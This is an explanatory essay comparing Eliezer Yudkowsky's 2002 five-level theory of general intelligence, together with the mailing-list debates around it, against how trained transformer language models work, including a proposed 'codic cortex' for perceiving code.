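# Code, modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation: a five-level design for general intelligence and its counterparts in transformers

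## The 2002 theory and the networks it is compared with

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a theoretical paper about how to build a machine that can learn and solve problems in many fields. It proposes that such a mind needs five levels of organization, each resting on the one below: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky called the theory deliberative general intelligence, or DGI. Engineers make the AI systems of the 2020s by training large neural networks, mostly of a type called the transformer, on enormous quantities of text and other data, and do not design such levels into them. The paper made definite claims about what intelligence requires and who would have to build it, so those claims can be checked against these networks.

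### The paper and its purpose

Yudkowsky wrote the paper as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He announced a draft on two mailing lists on 7 April 2002. The message survives in a reply from the next day, Houston (2002), *RE: PAPER*, in which a student of cognitive science went through the draft passage by passage. A wider announcement on 21 April, Yudkowsky (2002), *PAPER*, gave the title of the planned book as "Real AI". Springer published the book five years later as Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*. The editors, AI researchers with a design of their own, wrote in their introduction that DGI was still a conceptual design and amounted to a detailed theory in cognitive science, written with AI in mind. In an undated notice, *Singularity Institute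 releases 'Levels of Organization'*, Yudkowsky called the paper the institute's "shot at the problem" of a general theory of intelligence.

The theory supported Yudkowsky's plan for what he called seed AI, an AI designed to understand and modify its own design and to use each gain in ability to make further improvements. He argued that human evolution produced very complex animals first and general intelligence last. A seed AI would instead begin with crude versions of all the necessary subsystems, joined into a "complete but imbecilic mind", and would then help to improve itself. He expected a young system to improve only small parts of itself, against performance measures that the programmers supplied. He thought a project could not start with an unintelligent core and rely on self-improvement to make it intelligent, because self-improvement is useful only when there is already some intelligence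 to apply. The five levels describe the general intelligence that a seed AI would need beforehand.

In order from the bottom, the levels are these.

1. Code is the source code and data structures that programmers write directly, and its human equivalent is neurons and neural circuitry.
2. Sensory modalities are subsystems, such as sight and hearing in humans, that turn input into successive stages of features and also provide the workspace in which a mind forms mental images.
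3. Concepts are patterns that a mind abstracts from its experience and stores, and that it can then use both to recognise an image and to alter one, as when somebody who has the concept "red" imagines red grass.
4. Thoughts are one-time structures of concepts, with the sentence as the typical case, that build up or change a mental image.
5. Deliberation consists of sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan, design or discover something in pursuit of a goal in the world.

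Yudkowsky insisted that an intelligent system needed the right five levels, with the right modalities feeding the right concepts, although he allowed that an AI might do better with senses very different from human ones.

### The symbolic AI that the paper opposed

For decades many AI researchers had represented knowledge with symbols. A programmer would create a token (in the programming language LISP, an "atom") with a name such as *hamburger* and connect it to other tokens with labelled links, for example to show that a hamburger is a kind of food and contains beef. Such tokens and their links form a semantic network. A token has no inner structure, so any meaning it has must come from its links.

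To get conclusions out of the network, programmers added rules. Goertzel and Pennachin give the standard example from term logic, in which "A → B" says that A is a special case of B:

(A → B and B → C) ⇒ A → C

A program with this rule derives "a hamburger is food" from "a hamburger is a sandwich" and "a sandwich is food". Expert systems similarly stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s, aimed to do the same for common sense, and people entered its knowledge as logical formulas.

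Yudkowsky thought this hopeless, and the 2002 text calls semantic networks "poisonous to AI research". (The printed chapter has "completely bankrupt" instead.) His test was to replace every name in a network with a random label. Nobody could then tell whether G0025 had meant *hamburger* or *chair*, which suggested to him that the meaning had been in the programmer's head all along. He cited the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The rules had a related defect. If X overtakes Y on the road from A to B, then X is nearer to B than Y is. A person sees this by picturing the road, but a rule-based system needs someone to write it down, along with endless similar facts. Yudkowsky thought the designers had tried to build concepts and thoughts without the levels underneath.

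Goertzel and Pennachin, the book's editors, also complained that classical logic has no natural way to handle uncertainty and no strategy for choosing among the vast number of inferences that are valid at any moment. But they thought that whether a system uses logic matters less than whether it learns from experience or receives its knowledge from experts as ready-made propositions. DGI falls between the two, because the machine learns its concepts from experience but programmers build its sensory modalities.

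Yudkowsky gave neural networks a modest place in this picture, listing them with search trees and genetic algorithms as tools that work on their own and need no store of existing complexity. He granted that, given enough computing power, one could train them on any problem with a smooth enough path to a solution. He called this "generically intelligent" and held that it fell short of general intelligence.

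### How a transformer works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, in 2017, at first for translation. Language models of this type repeatedly take a stretch of text, such as "The glass bulb fell and it", and compute how probable each possible continuation is.

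A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. This text becomes six tokens, assuming that the vocabulary contains each word whole. The number for "bulb" has no more inherent meaning than G0025 had, and a network trained only on text begins in much the same position as Harnad's student with the dictionary.

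The network then looks up each number in a table and finds a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which is the token's embedding. The entries in the table are parameters, so training sets them. The six embeddings start off six running activation vectors, one for each position in the sentence, and these pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer takes the current vectors as its input and adds its own output to them. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing x for the vector at one position, a layer does this:

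x ← x + attention(x, and the vectors at earlier positions)
x ← x + feed-forward(x)

Layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, so what an early layer adds can remain available to a much later one.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query q, the key k and the value v. To update position i, the head compares that position's query with the key of every position j up to and including i. The score is the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the value vectors with these weights. In the example, a head at the last position, "it", might give most of its weight to "bulb" and so move information about the bulb to "it".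 If a head in an earlier layer has already moved information about "glass" to the position of "bulb", that information is included too. Each layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (classically, setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result back down to the original length. This lets the network respond to combinations. For example, if the vector at "it" carries both *made of glass* and *has fallen*, a feed-forward block could add something that makes words for breaking more likely. Real networks spread such work over many heads and blocks and may reach the same word in another way, so experiments are needed to find out how they do it.

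After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at "it" by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For example, "broke" might get 0.4 and "shattered" 0.2. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until it has written a whole page.

All the parameters begin as random numbers. In training, the network predicts the next token in real text, and the actual next token is the correct answer. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. If the text continues with "broke", a probability of 0.4 gives a loss of about 0.9, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss,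 and the training program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Engineers call this end-to-end training because the program adjusts every part of the network together to meet a single objective, and nobody specifies what any intermediate stage should compute. The same procedure works for pictures and sound, once a program has cut them into pieces and turned the pieces into vectors.

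After next-token training, a model can continue text plausibly but does not yet answer questions well, so developers add a later stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes complete answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program changes the parameters to make highly rated answers more probable. The scoring procedure can be, for instance, a second network that imitates human preferences or an automatic check of a mathematical result. When the score depends only on the final result, the model's intermediate steps can take whatever form leads to good results. Models trained this way to write long intermediate steps are called reasoning models, and the steps are called chain of thought.

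### Instruments for studying a trained network

Nobody writes the contents of a network's activation vectors, so researchers have to discover what is in them. Four terms recur in that work.

A feature direction is a direction in the space of activation vectors that corresponds to a property of the input or output, such as the text being in French. The dot product of an activation vector with that direction measures how strongly the property is present.

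A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations without changing the network. If a probe can accurately predict whether the object under discussion is made of glass in sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry this information.

Steering means changing a network's behaviour by adding a multiple of a feature direction to its activations while it runs. For example, adding the direction for French might make a model answer an English question in French.

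A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions from a large learned set. Researchers use it to find directions they had not thought to look for. They must then work out what each one stands for, usually from the texts in which it is active.

### What the comparison asks

Comparing the theory with these networks raises two questions. The first is which of the five levels have a counterpart in a trained transformer. A counterpart must do the work that the theory assigns to the level; a shared name is not enough. The second is which of the paper's assumptions about how such a mind could arise turned out false when end-to-end training succeeded. The paper could be right on one question and wrong on the other. For example, if a network contained something that did the job of a sensory modality, this would support the paper's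 account of what a mind is made of, but count against its expectation that programmers would have to build that part.

The word "layer" can cause confusion because it has three meanings here. Yudkowsky often used it for the levels of his theory, and also for the stages of processing within a single modality such as vision. The third meaning is the layers of a transformer, which all share one design and differ only in the numbers learned in training. The five levels differ in kind, as a cell differs from an organ, so a network with sixty layers does not have sixty levels, and its third layer is not the concept level. A level's counterpart, if there is one, could span many layers, or exist only in the text that a model produces over thousands of passes through all its layers.

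## Why the theory divides a mind into five levels, starting with code

Yudkowsky described intelligence as a supersystem, meaning a system of many specialised parts that depend on one another, and did not believe that it has a single essence. He compared the parts to organs. A heart does not directly help an animal catch prey, but it supplies oxygen to the rest of the body, and the animal dies without it. Yudkowsky thought that much of the mind consists of parts with internal jobs like this, and that people overlook them because they cannot observe them through introspection. For example, people who remember a birthday party do not remember how the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stored the memory.

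### The case against a single principle

Yudkowsky based much of his case on evolution, following the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Suppose that an eye needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that each gene independently occurs in 20% of a population. Only one individual in 3,125 (0.2⁵) would have a complete eye, so a gene for one part would almost never help its carrier. A complicated organ can therefore persist only if nearly every member of the species has all the genes for it. Yudkowsky concluded that the differences that make one person smarter than another are superficial. He wanted AI researchers to explain the much larger body of machinery that distinguishes a human from an amoeba.

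This is a good reason to expect many different parts in a human brain, but a weaker reason to expect them in a machine, because evolution can only make small, immediately useful changes to what already exists, and an engineer has no such limit. Yudkowsky acknowledged the difference and called evolution "a dangerous template". Still, he thought anyone who simplified the human design should worry about leaving out something important.

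Yudkowsky used the name "physics envy" for the hope of finding one simple process behind all of intelligence. Physicists make progress by discovering an unknown layer beneath familiar events. AI researchers already know their bottom layer, which is ones and zeros, but this helps them little, just as atomic theory is little help in building a bicycle. Yudkowsky also thought physics envy made the field wasteful, because each project took up one idea as the possible essence of intelligence and the field discarded the idea when it fell short. His example was EURISKO, an earlier program by Douglas Lenat that worked with rules of thumb it could modify. It produced impressive, if disputed, results, but later projects hardly reused its design, and apparently even Lenat's own Cyc did not.

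Yudkowsky accepted that past failures to build intelligence without senses did little to prove that intelligence needs them, since researchers had also failed to build intelligence that could not recognise faces or walk on two legs. He acknowledged that his case depended on showing what the senses do for the rest of the mind.

### Two errors and an arithmetic lesson

Yudkowsky arranged the parts of a supersystem in levels, though they could in principle sit side by side. His model was again the body, where atoms make up molecules, followed by proteins, cells, tissues, organs and organ systems. He did not think the higher levels simply emerge from the lower ones, since natural selection has acted on each of them.

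He thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to implement a process "too close to the token level". A designer who does this programs the relations between the visible units of an activity, such as words or numbers, without building whatever normally produces them. He used addition as an example.

Imagine researchers who do not know how a computer adds. They set out to build an expert system for arithmetic by entering facts, for instance that twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. If the numbers are 32 bits long, each can take 2³² values, so the number of pairs is

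2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

and the researchers must enter that many sums. A real processor stores no sums. It treats 21 as 10101 and 16 as 10000 and works from right to left, one column at a time. In each column it combines two bits and any carry from the column before, which gives only eight possible cases. The first four columns here give 1, 0, 1 and 0, the fifth gives 0 with 1 to carry, and the result is 100101, or 37. The same small rule, repeated 32 times, covers every pair in the table.

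Yudkowsky imagined a field called Artificial Addition that had missed this. Volunteers would type in sums over the Internet, philosophers would debate how the token *thirty-seven* gets its meaning, and optimists would blame the field's failure on slow computers.

He then admitted that the analogy was partly unfair, because even if such a project would suffer in the way he described, AI's real troubles might have had a different cause. The analogy also made semantic networks look better than they are. A Martian who read the arithmetic program could work out from its regularities that it was about addition, whereas a semantic network fails Yudkowsky's random-label test. He thought an arithmetic expert system, which omits one level of organization, might be repairable, but a semantic network omits several. He did not mention that the analogy also assumes people must understand the lower process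 before a machine can use it. A network trained on examples may find a working procedure even if no one understands that process.

The second-worst error, according to Yudkowsky, is to confuse what designers can build in with what a mind has to learn. Humans evolved circuitry that responds to edges, shading and motion, and the ability to form visual categories, but they did not evolve a butterfly category. Someone learns that category by seeing butterflies, and it includes memories of particular butterflies, a link to other fluttering things, and the ability to picture a blue one. A programmer who wrote a butterfly-recogniser by hand would be unlikely to have the patience to supply all this.

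He thought hand-made knowledge had two further defects. The system might be unable to modify content that it could not have produced itself (opacity), and it would lack the related ideas that it would have picked up while learning the content for itself (isolation). He allowed programmers to supply a few starter concepts, provided that the AI replaced them with its own as early as possible.

### Wired, learned and invented

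These distinctions determine the order of the three middle levels. Yudkowsky matched each level with a source and a kind of regularity in the world.

| Level | Source | Regularity |
|---|---|---|
| Modalities | wired | invariant |
| Concepts | learned | recurrent |
| Thoughts | invented | nonrecurrent |

Some features of the environment never change, such as the geometry of surfaces and light, so it is useful to have a response to them wired in. Individual butterflies come and go, but others will appear, so a stored concept of a butterfly is useful. The exact situation a person faces at a given moment may never recur, so it requires a new thought.

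The scheme is looser than the table suggests. Yudkowsky placed the hippocampus on the modality level although it is not a sense, and he warned that the order wired, learned, invented does not always match the order modality, concept, thought. "Wired" is also less rigid than it sounds. In humans, he wrote, genes specify an initial layout and a procedure by which the circuits wire themselves, and exposure to the environment completes the wiring. For an AI, he replaced this process with structure that programmers know in advance and specify directly. A network with a fixed architecture and adjustable parameters is closer to his description of humans than to his plan for the machine.

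Ben Goertzel, one of the book's two editors, challenged the distinction between learning and invention on SL4, a mailing list that had received the draft. He argued that people can invent concepts, since Moore and Penrose invented the pseudoinverse of a matrix, which he had only learned from a textbook. Yudkowsky answered on 13 April 2002 that an inventor does both. Deliberation produces a new mental image, and a separate process on the concept level then abstracts a concept from it. Goertzel replied the same night that an idea seemed to him a real concept as soon as he started thinking about it, whether or not it had a name. In May Yudkowsky traced the dispute to Novamente, Goertzel's AI system, which represented single concepts and structures of concepts in the same way. Yudkowsky regarded what Goertzel called a concept as still a thought. This answer preserves the table, but it turns "learned"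 and "invented" into names for stages in a process, so a counterexample like the pseudoinverse can no longer count against it.

Yudkowsky warned that the five levels are "Necessary But Not Sufficient". Knowing that a body consists of cells, tissues and organs is not enough to design one, but a designer needs to know whether a given thing is an organ or a protein.

### What programmers may write

Yudkowsky estimated that a list of all the issues at the code level, including how to run a program on many computers at once, would fill at least a third of a complete account of how to build a general AI. But much of what he said about this level concerned what designers must not do.

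Ordinary programmers solve a problem by working out how a person would solve it and translating that procedure into instructions. Good programmers also generalise, replacing many special cases with one routine. Yudkowsky regarded both habits as dangerous in AI because they produce code that corresponds to the contents of the programmer's mind, while the project needs code that corresponds to the processes by which a mind produces those contents. In his view, programmers could write the modalities and similar subsystems, and any technical support these need, but should not write thoughts, knowledge or methods of solving problems. He believed that an AI developer's most important skill was "knowing what *not* to program".

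A transformer satisfies this prohibition about as fully as possible. Its code defines matrix multiplications, attention and a training procedure, and contains no facts about butterflies. But the code also lacks most of what Yudkowsky expected at this level, because nobody has written the specialised subsystems.

### Crystalline code and smooth landscapes

Yudkowsky called most human-written code "crystalline". Such a program is a long chain of steps, each dependent on the ones before, and flipping a random bit in it will usually crash it. A similar disturbance to a neural network tends to make its output only slightly worse.

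He explained the difference with fitness landscapes, an idea from evolutionary biology. A fitness landscape is a map on which each point is a possible version of an organism or a program, neighbouring points differ by one small change, and height shows how well each version works. The landscape is smooth if neighbouring points have similar heights. Evolution needs smoothness because every improvement begins as a random error. Living things have a long history of errors that did not kill them, but human-written code does not. The programmer's thoughts are resilient, because a small change in them would probably produce slightly different but working code, while the code itself is fragile.

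Two days after his exchange with Goertzel, Yudkowsky quantified how much the lack of a smooth path matters. He measured the distance between two designs by the computing power a system needs to get from one to the other. Suppose it takes 1,000 attempts to get from P to Q, and another 1,000 from Q to R. A system that can recognise Q as an improvement can search for one step at a time, and needs about 2,000 attempts in all. If Q looks no better than P, the system has to search for both steps together, which takes about 1,000 × 1,000, or 1,000,000, attempts. With more steps to find together, the search soon becomes hopeless.

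Goertzel objected to the word "smooth". He said that a landscape with peaks and valleys at every scale is fractal, and that calling it smooth departs from standard usage. Yudkowsky conceded that he might mean "smoothed" or "tractable", since all that mattered was a series of short steps upward.

Yudkowsky did not expect a new programming language to make code error-tolerant, and suggested that designers build in error tolerance as one explicit feature among many. Concepts would be error-tolerant for a different reason, because a concept that a mind has abstracted from messy experience will also cope with messy new cases. The paper remarks that error tolerance makes artificial neural networks easier to train than human-written code. Gradient descent exploits this property. Yudkowsky thought programmers would have to imitate it, but he did not propose building the whole mind from neural networks.

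### What neurons do easily and what computers do easily

Programmers who wanted to copy a mental process onto a computer would also have to allow for the difference in hardware. According to Yudkowsky, neural tissue is naturally good at completing partial patterns, noticing similarity and repetition, sorting things into clusters, learning from training, and doing an enormous number of things at once. Computers are better at exact arithmetic, copying and retrieving data without loss, recording their own operations, and carrying out very long sequences of steps.

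The last point follows from the difference in speed between neurons and computers. Yudkowsky assumed that a neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does within a second can involve at most about 200 sequential steps, however many neurons take part in each. A computer of 2002 ran at about two billion cycles a second. In his example of memory retrieval, the brain might find a relevant memory by comparing the current mental image with all its stored memories at once, because it has no time for anything subtler. A programmer could try to reproduce this "massive compare" on a cluster of computers, or could use another method, such as filing memories so that similar ones land in the same place. An AI that used the second method might miss associations obvious to people and make up for it with longer chains of reasoning.

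Houston, the student who had commented on the draft, disputed several of the numbers. Some neurons he had studied reached about 1,000 spikes a second. The paper also used Anders Sandberg's measure of how many of a system's clock ticks pass while a signal crosses it, and gave about 1 for the brain. Houston counted the neurons along the way and arrived at 5 or more. He also thought that chemical signalling inside each neuron might carry as much information as the spikes, and that cognition is parallel at all levels apart from a few bottlenecks such as speech.

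These corrections partly cancel out. Faster neurons would allow more steps, but if a signal takes five ticks to cross the brain, a process that needs the whole brain at every step gets only 40 steps a second at 200 ticks a second. If Houston is right about chemistry, each step could do far more than Yudkowsky assumed, which is a bigger problem for his argument.

Yudkowsky's remarks on hardware have held up well. He expected parallel software to be one of AI developers' greatest challenges. Houston replied that parallel computing is expensive in general but can be cheap once the algorithm is fixed, as people in computational pharmacology had found. Transformer developers benefit from this because nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, and chip designers can build for it. The networks are wide and shallow by the standards of ordinary software. One with sixty layers applies 120 blocks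 in sequence before it chooses a token, and each attention head carries out a massive compare on a small scale, matching a query against every earlier position in the text.

### Generic or general

The deepest disagreement on SL4 was about learning. Goertzel held that any black-box optimisation method, including evolution and some neural networks, already has a kind of general intelligence but uses too many resources. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Patterns and intelligence* that resource use was what mattered. In his usage, a process contributes to general intelligence only if it reduces the resources needed to solve a wide range of problems. He compared the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played him. The two were roughly evenly matched, although Kasparov considered fewer than two moves a second and Deep Blue considered many millions. Kasparov's patterns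 were far more complicated than the machine's and did far more to make chess tractable.

By this test an untrained network is only generic. But the test also applies to trained networks, and one that had already learned a great deal might make many new problems easier to solve, even though its training algorithm did not. Yudkowsky did not address that possibility in his reply.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel also argued over whether a young AI could learn from the Internet. Yudkowsky said it couldn't, because web pages are written for people who already understand the world. He thought an AI without that understanding would find only links and recurring opaque symbols, with no path from simple ideas to complex ones. Goertzel thought an AI could start with financial and biological databases and move on to language connected with them. Developers of language models later started with text, which Yudkowsky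 had ruled out and Goertzel had wanted to postpone.

Goertzel concluded that the levels could "*stand*" on their own but could not run. He wrote that they might be enough for dogs and rabbits, but that human creativity also required a mind to open up its concepts and recombine their insides. He also complained that Yudkowsky used ordinary terms in slightly unusual senses without defining them. Yudkowsky replied more bluntly in May that Novamente had the wrong components on the wrong levels. That November, he wrote elsewhere about reading the paper that "either you get it or you don't". Sandberg objected that this presupposes a theory so clear that anyone who follows it will follow all of it. Yudkowsky answered that he needed only enough people who understood it to help build a seed AI.

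By July 2006, Yudkowsky had become critical of the paper. He wrote to Eric Baum, the author of a book on the nature of thought, that the paper was still a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved, but that he no longer accepted "complexity" as an explanation. He now put the word in the same class as "magic", because calling a process complex without knowing specifically how doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. He called his earlier insistence on complexity "the right mistake to make at the time" because it had driven him to study many subjects, which he would not have done if he had believed intelligence was simple.

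## Sensory modalities as the part programmers were to build

Yudkowsky left the sensory modalities for the programmers to build. He thought the machinery that analyses what a mind senses must also produce what it imagines, which the neuroscience of his day did not require.

### Feature detectors and feature controllers

His model was human vision. The retina has about 100 million rods and 5 million cones, the cells that respond to light, but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres, so the retina has to condense the picture before sending it to the brain. Its first stage replaces brightness with contrasts between each point and its surroundings, and later cells respond to features such as moving edges and colour differences. The primary visual cortex then picks out orientation, motion, colour and depth, and areas beyond it recognise and locate objects. At each stage, feature detectors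 combine features from earlier stages into more complex ones.

Evolution could build this system gradually. A light-sensitive spot on the skin is useful by itself, and once the first detectors exist, adding a second stage is a small change. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to work in small steps too, because concepts would later have to connect with these features, and he thought they could not connect with one huge, opaque routine.

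DGI adds feature controllers, each of which puts into an image the feature that its matching detector recognizes. When the system imagines a cube, for example, a controller for the whole shape would set the controllers for its faces, which would set those for the edges, and so on down to the shading. Because the image is built in stages, the system can detect a conflict, such as two solid objects in the same place, before it fills in the details.

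Yudkowsky called controllers the local inverses of detectors. A detector has no exact inverse because it discards information. Many different images contain a vertical edge, for example, so detecting one is not enough to reconstruct the image. A controller therefore has to modify the image already present, and the other active features determine the remaining details.

He expected each piece of circuitry to act as both detector and controller, and the brain's wiring was some evidence for this. In the cat, about a million nerve fibres run to the visual cortex from the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, and about ten million run back. Brain scans had shown that imagining something activates the primary visual cortex. Psychologists had found that imagined patterns can leave colour after-effects like those of real patterns, but weaker.

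But the returning fibres had no agreed explanation, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that feature controllers were compatible with the neuroscience of the time but not part of it. The fibres might serve only perception, for instance by using a guess about the whole object to sharpen a blurred outline, and he thought they could well have begun that way. His main reason for requiring controllers came from the next level up, where a single learned concept has to both recognise red things and make an imagined thing red.

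### Invariants, not regularities

A designer still has to decide which features to detect. Yudkowsky proposed that they should capture what stays the same when the input changes, whereas the usual answer was that they should reflect the regularities of the environment. His example came from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who had asked why humans have three kinds of cone cell.

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on two things. At each wavelength λ,

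C(λ) = E(λ) × S(λ)

where E is the light falling on the surface and S is the fraction that the surface reflects. Each kind of cone adds up C over the visible range, from about 400 to 700 nanometres, weighted by its own sensitivity, so the eye gets three numbers for each patch. These numbers do not separate E from S. A reddish object in bluish light can send the eye the same light as a bluish object in reddish light.

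It takes roughly five to seven numbers to describe a natural surface's reflectance accurately. Human colour vision uses three, which would be too few if its purpose were to record every difference between surfaces. Some surfaces therefore look the same colour to people although they reflect light differently.

Natural light is simpler, and three dimensions accounted for the variation among 622 daylight spectra measured in many kinds of weather and at many times of day. One is brightness. The second runs from yellow to blue, because direct sunlight is yellower than the skylight that reaches shaded places. The third runs from red to green and depends on the height of the sun and the amount of water vapour in the air. Shepard (1990), in *Possible evolutionary basis for trichromacy*, argued that any visual system, natural or artificial, needs three colour channels to compensate for this variation.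 On this account, human vision gives up some ability to distinguish surfaces so that a surface looks the same colour at noon and at sunset. The compensation can fail under lamps whose spectra fall outside the natural range.

Three colour channels are not enough by themselves to separate the colours of surfaces from the colour of the light. If a scene contains n surfaces, and it takes three numbers to describe the colour of each surface and three more to describe the light, the system has 3n + 3 unknowns but only 3n readings. It is three readings short however many surfaces there are, so it needs a further assumption, for example that the colours in a scene average out to grey. Brainard suggests in *Color Constancy* that the visual system resolves the ambiguity by analysing many regions of the image together.

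The evolutionary half of the argument is also less certain than Yudkowsky made it sound. Shepard wrote that natural selection "may have favored" three channels for this reason. Most mammals have two kinds of cone and many birds have four, although they live under the same sun. But Yudkowsky's advice to designers does not depend on the number of channels. He wanted them to find out how the input can change while the thing stays the same, and to choose features that cancel out the change.

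Other visual invariants work the same way. If a person tips a chess pawn slightly, the signals from the retina change, but the person sees the same pawn at a new angle. Yudkowsky assigned this recognition to the modality level because it concerns the identity of one object, whereas seeing that two butterflies belong to one category happens at the concept level.

He also warned against making a modality too general. Rods and cones respond to any pattern of light, but every later stage relies on the orderliness of the natural world. He thought a set of features that worked equally well on every possible input would probably be extracting the wrong information. He was wary of special-case branches in the code too, because complex "if-then" decisions are typical of deliberation and would disturb the smooth flow of features that concepts depend on.

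### Three senses for a young AI

Yudkowsky advised against giving an early AI human senses. Human vision is very complicated and takes a great deal of computation, and nobody understood it well enough to copy it. A copy based only on the accepted neuroscience might leave out the feature controllers. He proposed placing the AI in simulated environments, inside the computer but outside the AI, and designing senses to fit them.

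He suggested three modalities, in order of increasing difficulty. The first was for billiard balls that obey Newton's laws. The second was for a Go board of 100 by 100 points, which has 10,000 points compared with 361 on a standard board. The third was for interpreted computer code. The environments had to reproduce important aspects of real life, including uncertainty, events that demand a response in real time, and wholes made of parts. He did not want toy worlds in which logical formulas already described everything of interest.

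In one respect, though, they would be much easier than real life. Most of the machinery of human vision works out which solid, moving objects produced the light on the retina. Yudkowsky recommended leaving this problem out. The AI's equivalent of rods and cones would receive the simulation's own data, such as the true positions of the balls, and the modality would begin by building features from that data.

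He expected that if the same programmers blurred the data on purpose and then wrote a modality to undo the blurring, the two efforts would cancel out and add little to general intelligence. He also called the simplification a dangerous step because it departed so far from biology. He granted that an AI that had to *learn* to reconstruct its environment might develop "interesting complexity as a result", but he did not pursue this because he was planning for programmers to write the modality.

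Yudkowsky likewise advised uniform resolution for early modalities, and accepted that they would be small and inefficient. The human eye sees fine detail only near the centre of the visual field, and full resolution everywhere would require a visual cortex with 10,000 times as many cells. But uneven resolution makes the brain's internal map of an object depend heavily on where the object appears, and a programmer would have to handle that complication in every later piece of the design. Yudkowsky acknowledged the opposing view that a system built around uniform resolution from the start might be hard to convert once it was mature.

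### A sense for code

The modality for code was the most ambitious of the three, and it mattered most to him because a seed AI would eventually have to work on its own program. He had proposed it two years before the paper in a design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, where he called it the "codic cortex" by analogy with the visual cortex. Readers on a mailing list had trouble working out what it was supposed to do.

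Hal Finney wrote on 20 May 2000 that he had never understood the idea of a codic cortex. It reminded him of the "watchmakers" in a series of science-fiction novels, animals that improve a coffee maker by instinct although they have never tasted coffee. He thought this impossible because nobody could improve a device without knowing what it was for. He asked whether the codic cortex would be more than an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Another member, Dan Fabulich, described it as a subsystem that would write code to specifications from the rest of the AI, and Matt Gingell replied that this, too, sounded like a compiler. Billy Brown then defended the idea, saying that specialised software, including a library of code generators, would gradually take over from conscious programming.

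In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) rejected the premise these readings shared. A codic cortex would perceive code, not write it, just as the visual cortex sees buildings but doesn't design them. A programmer reads a tic-tac-toe program line by line and soon has to rely on remembered conclusions about what each part does. An AI with the modality would take in the code and its higher features together, within the limits of its working memory. If the program used a pointer, a stored memory address, without checking that it was valid, the AI would notice the missing check much as a person notices an edge. To make this perception less brittle, he suggested running each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to build a statistical picture of what it does.

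He also explained why some existing software did not qualify as a sensory modality. Deep Blue evaluated individual chess positions but, as far as he knew, did not look for features that recurred across its whole search. A spreadsheet represents budgets well but does not support concept formation. A true modality would be useless without the rest of the mind.

This answers Finney, because the higher levels would handle the purpose of the code. But it doesn't answer a question Gingell had raised the same day, which was how, without outside feedback, the machine would tell a real improvement to itself from junk. By Yudkowsky's account, a codic cortex might perceive that a program was elegant without having elegance as a goal, so something else would have to supply the standard for judging improvements.

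In the paper, Yudkowsky made the problem more definite. He asked what features a modality must extract for an AI to perceive two programs for the Fibonacci sequence as "the same piece of code". Each number in this sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) is the sum of the two before it. The recursive program calls itself:

fib(n) = n if n < 2, otherwise fib(n − 1) + fib(n − 2)

The iterative program uses a loop:

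start with a = 0 and b = 1; n times over, replace (a, b) with (b, a + b); return a

The paper gives no answer. The texts have little in common apart from one addition, so the shared feature must be in the results or in how the calculation is organised.

Comparing programs' results on sample inputs can miss differences. Suppose one program stores its results in signed 32-bit integers, which can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. It will go wrong at n = 47, where the correct result is 2,971,215,073, but sampling n from 0 to 40 would not reveal the error.

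Comparing how the programs are organised works better in this case. The recursive program makes 15 calls to find fib(5), but only six are different, fib(0) to fib(5). If a detector merges the repeated calls, they form a chain in which each value depends on the two before it. The loop computes the same chain from the bottom up. A feature such as "each result is the sum of the previous two, starting from 0 and 1" would therefore be the same for both.

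That feature leaves out the amount of computation, which a programmer would care about. At n = 30 the recursive program makes 2,692,537 calls, whereas the loop runs 30 times. Computer scientists would normally call these two algorithms for one function. The modality would have to represent the amount of computation the way sight represents the angle of the pawn, as something that can vary while the object remains the same.

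Later readers of the paper doubted that code suits this kind of perception. Sight can discard most of its input because the world is repetitive, as with patches of the same wall, but code is too brittle for that. A modality might label a program "finds prime numbers", but only close inspection would distinguish that program from a faulty one that nearly works. Some programmers even hold contests to write malicious code that looks harmless. Another objection, from the theory of computation, was that many questions about what an arbitrary program does are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them in every case.

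The objection from undecidability is weaker than the one from the sensitivity of code to small errors. Yudkowsky never wanted a modality that could handle every possible program, and one that handled ordinary human-written code might still be useful. But he conceded in the paper that sensitivity to small errors would make code a very difficult subject. The colour example also helps less than it seems to, because designers of colour vision can start from measurements of how daylight varies, while nobody has a comparable list of the ways programmers can rewrite a program and preserve its algorithm.

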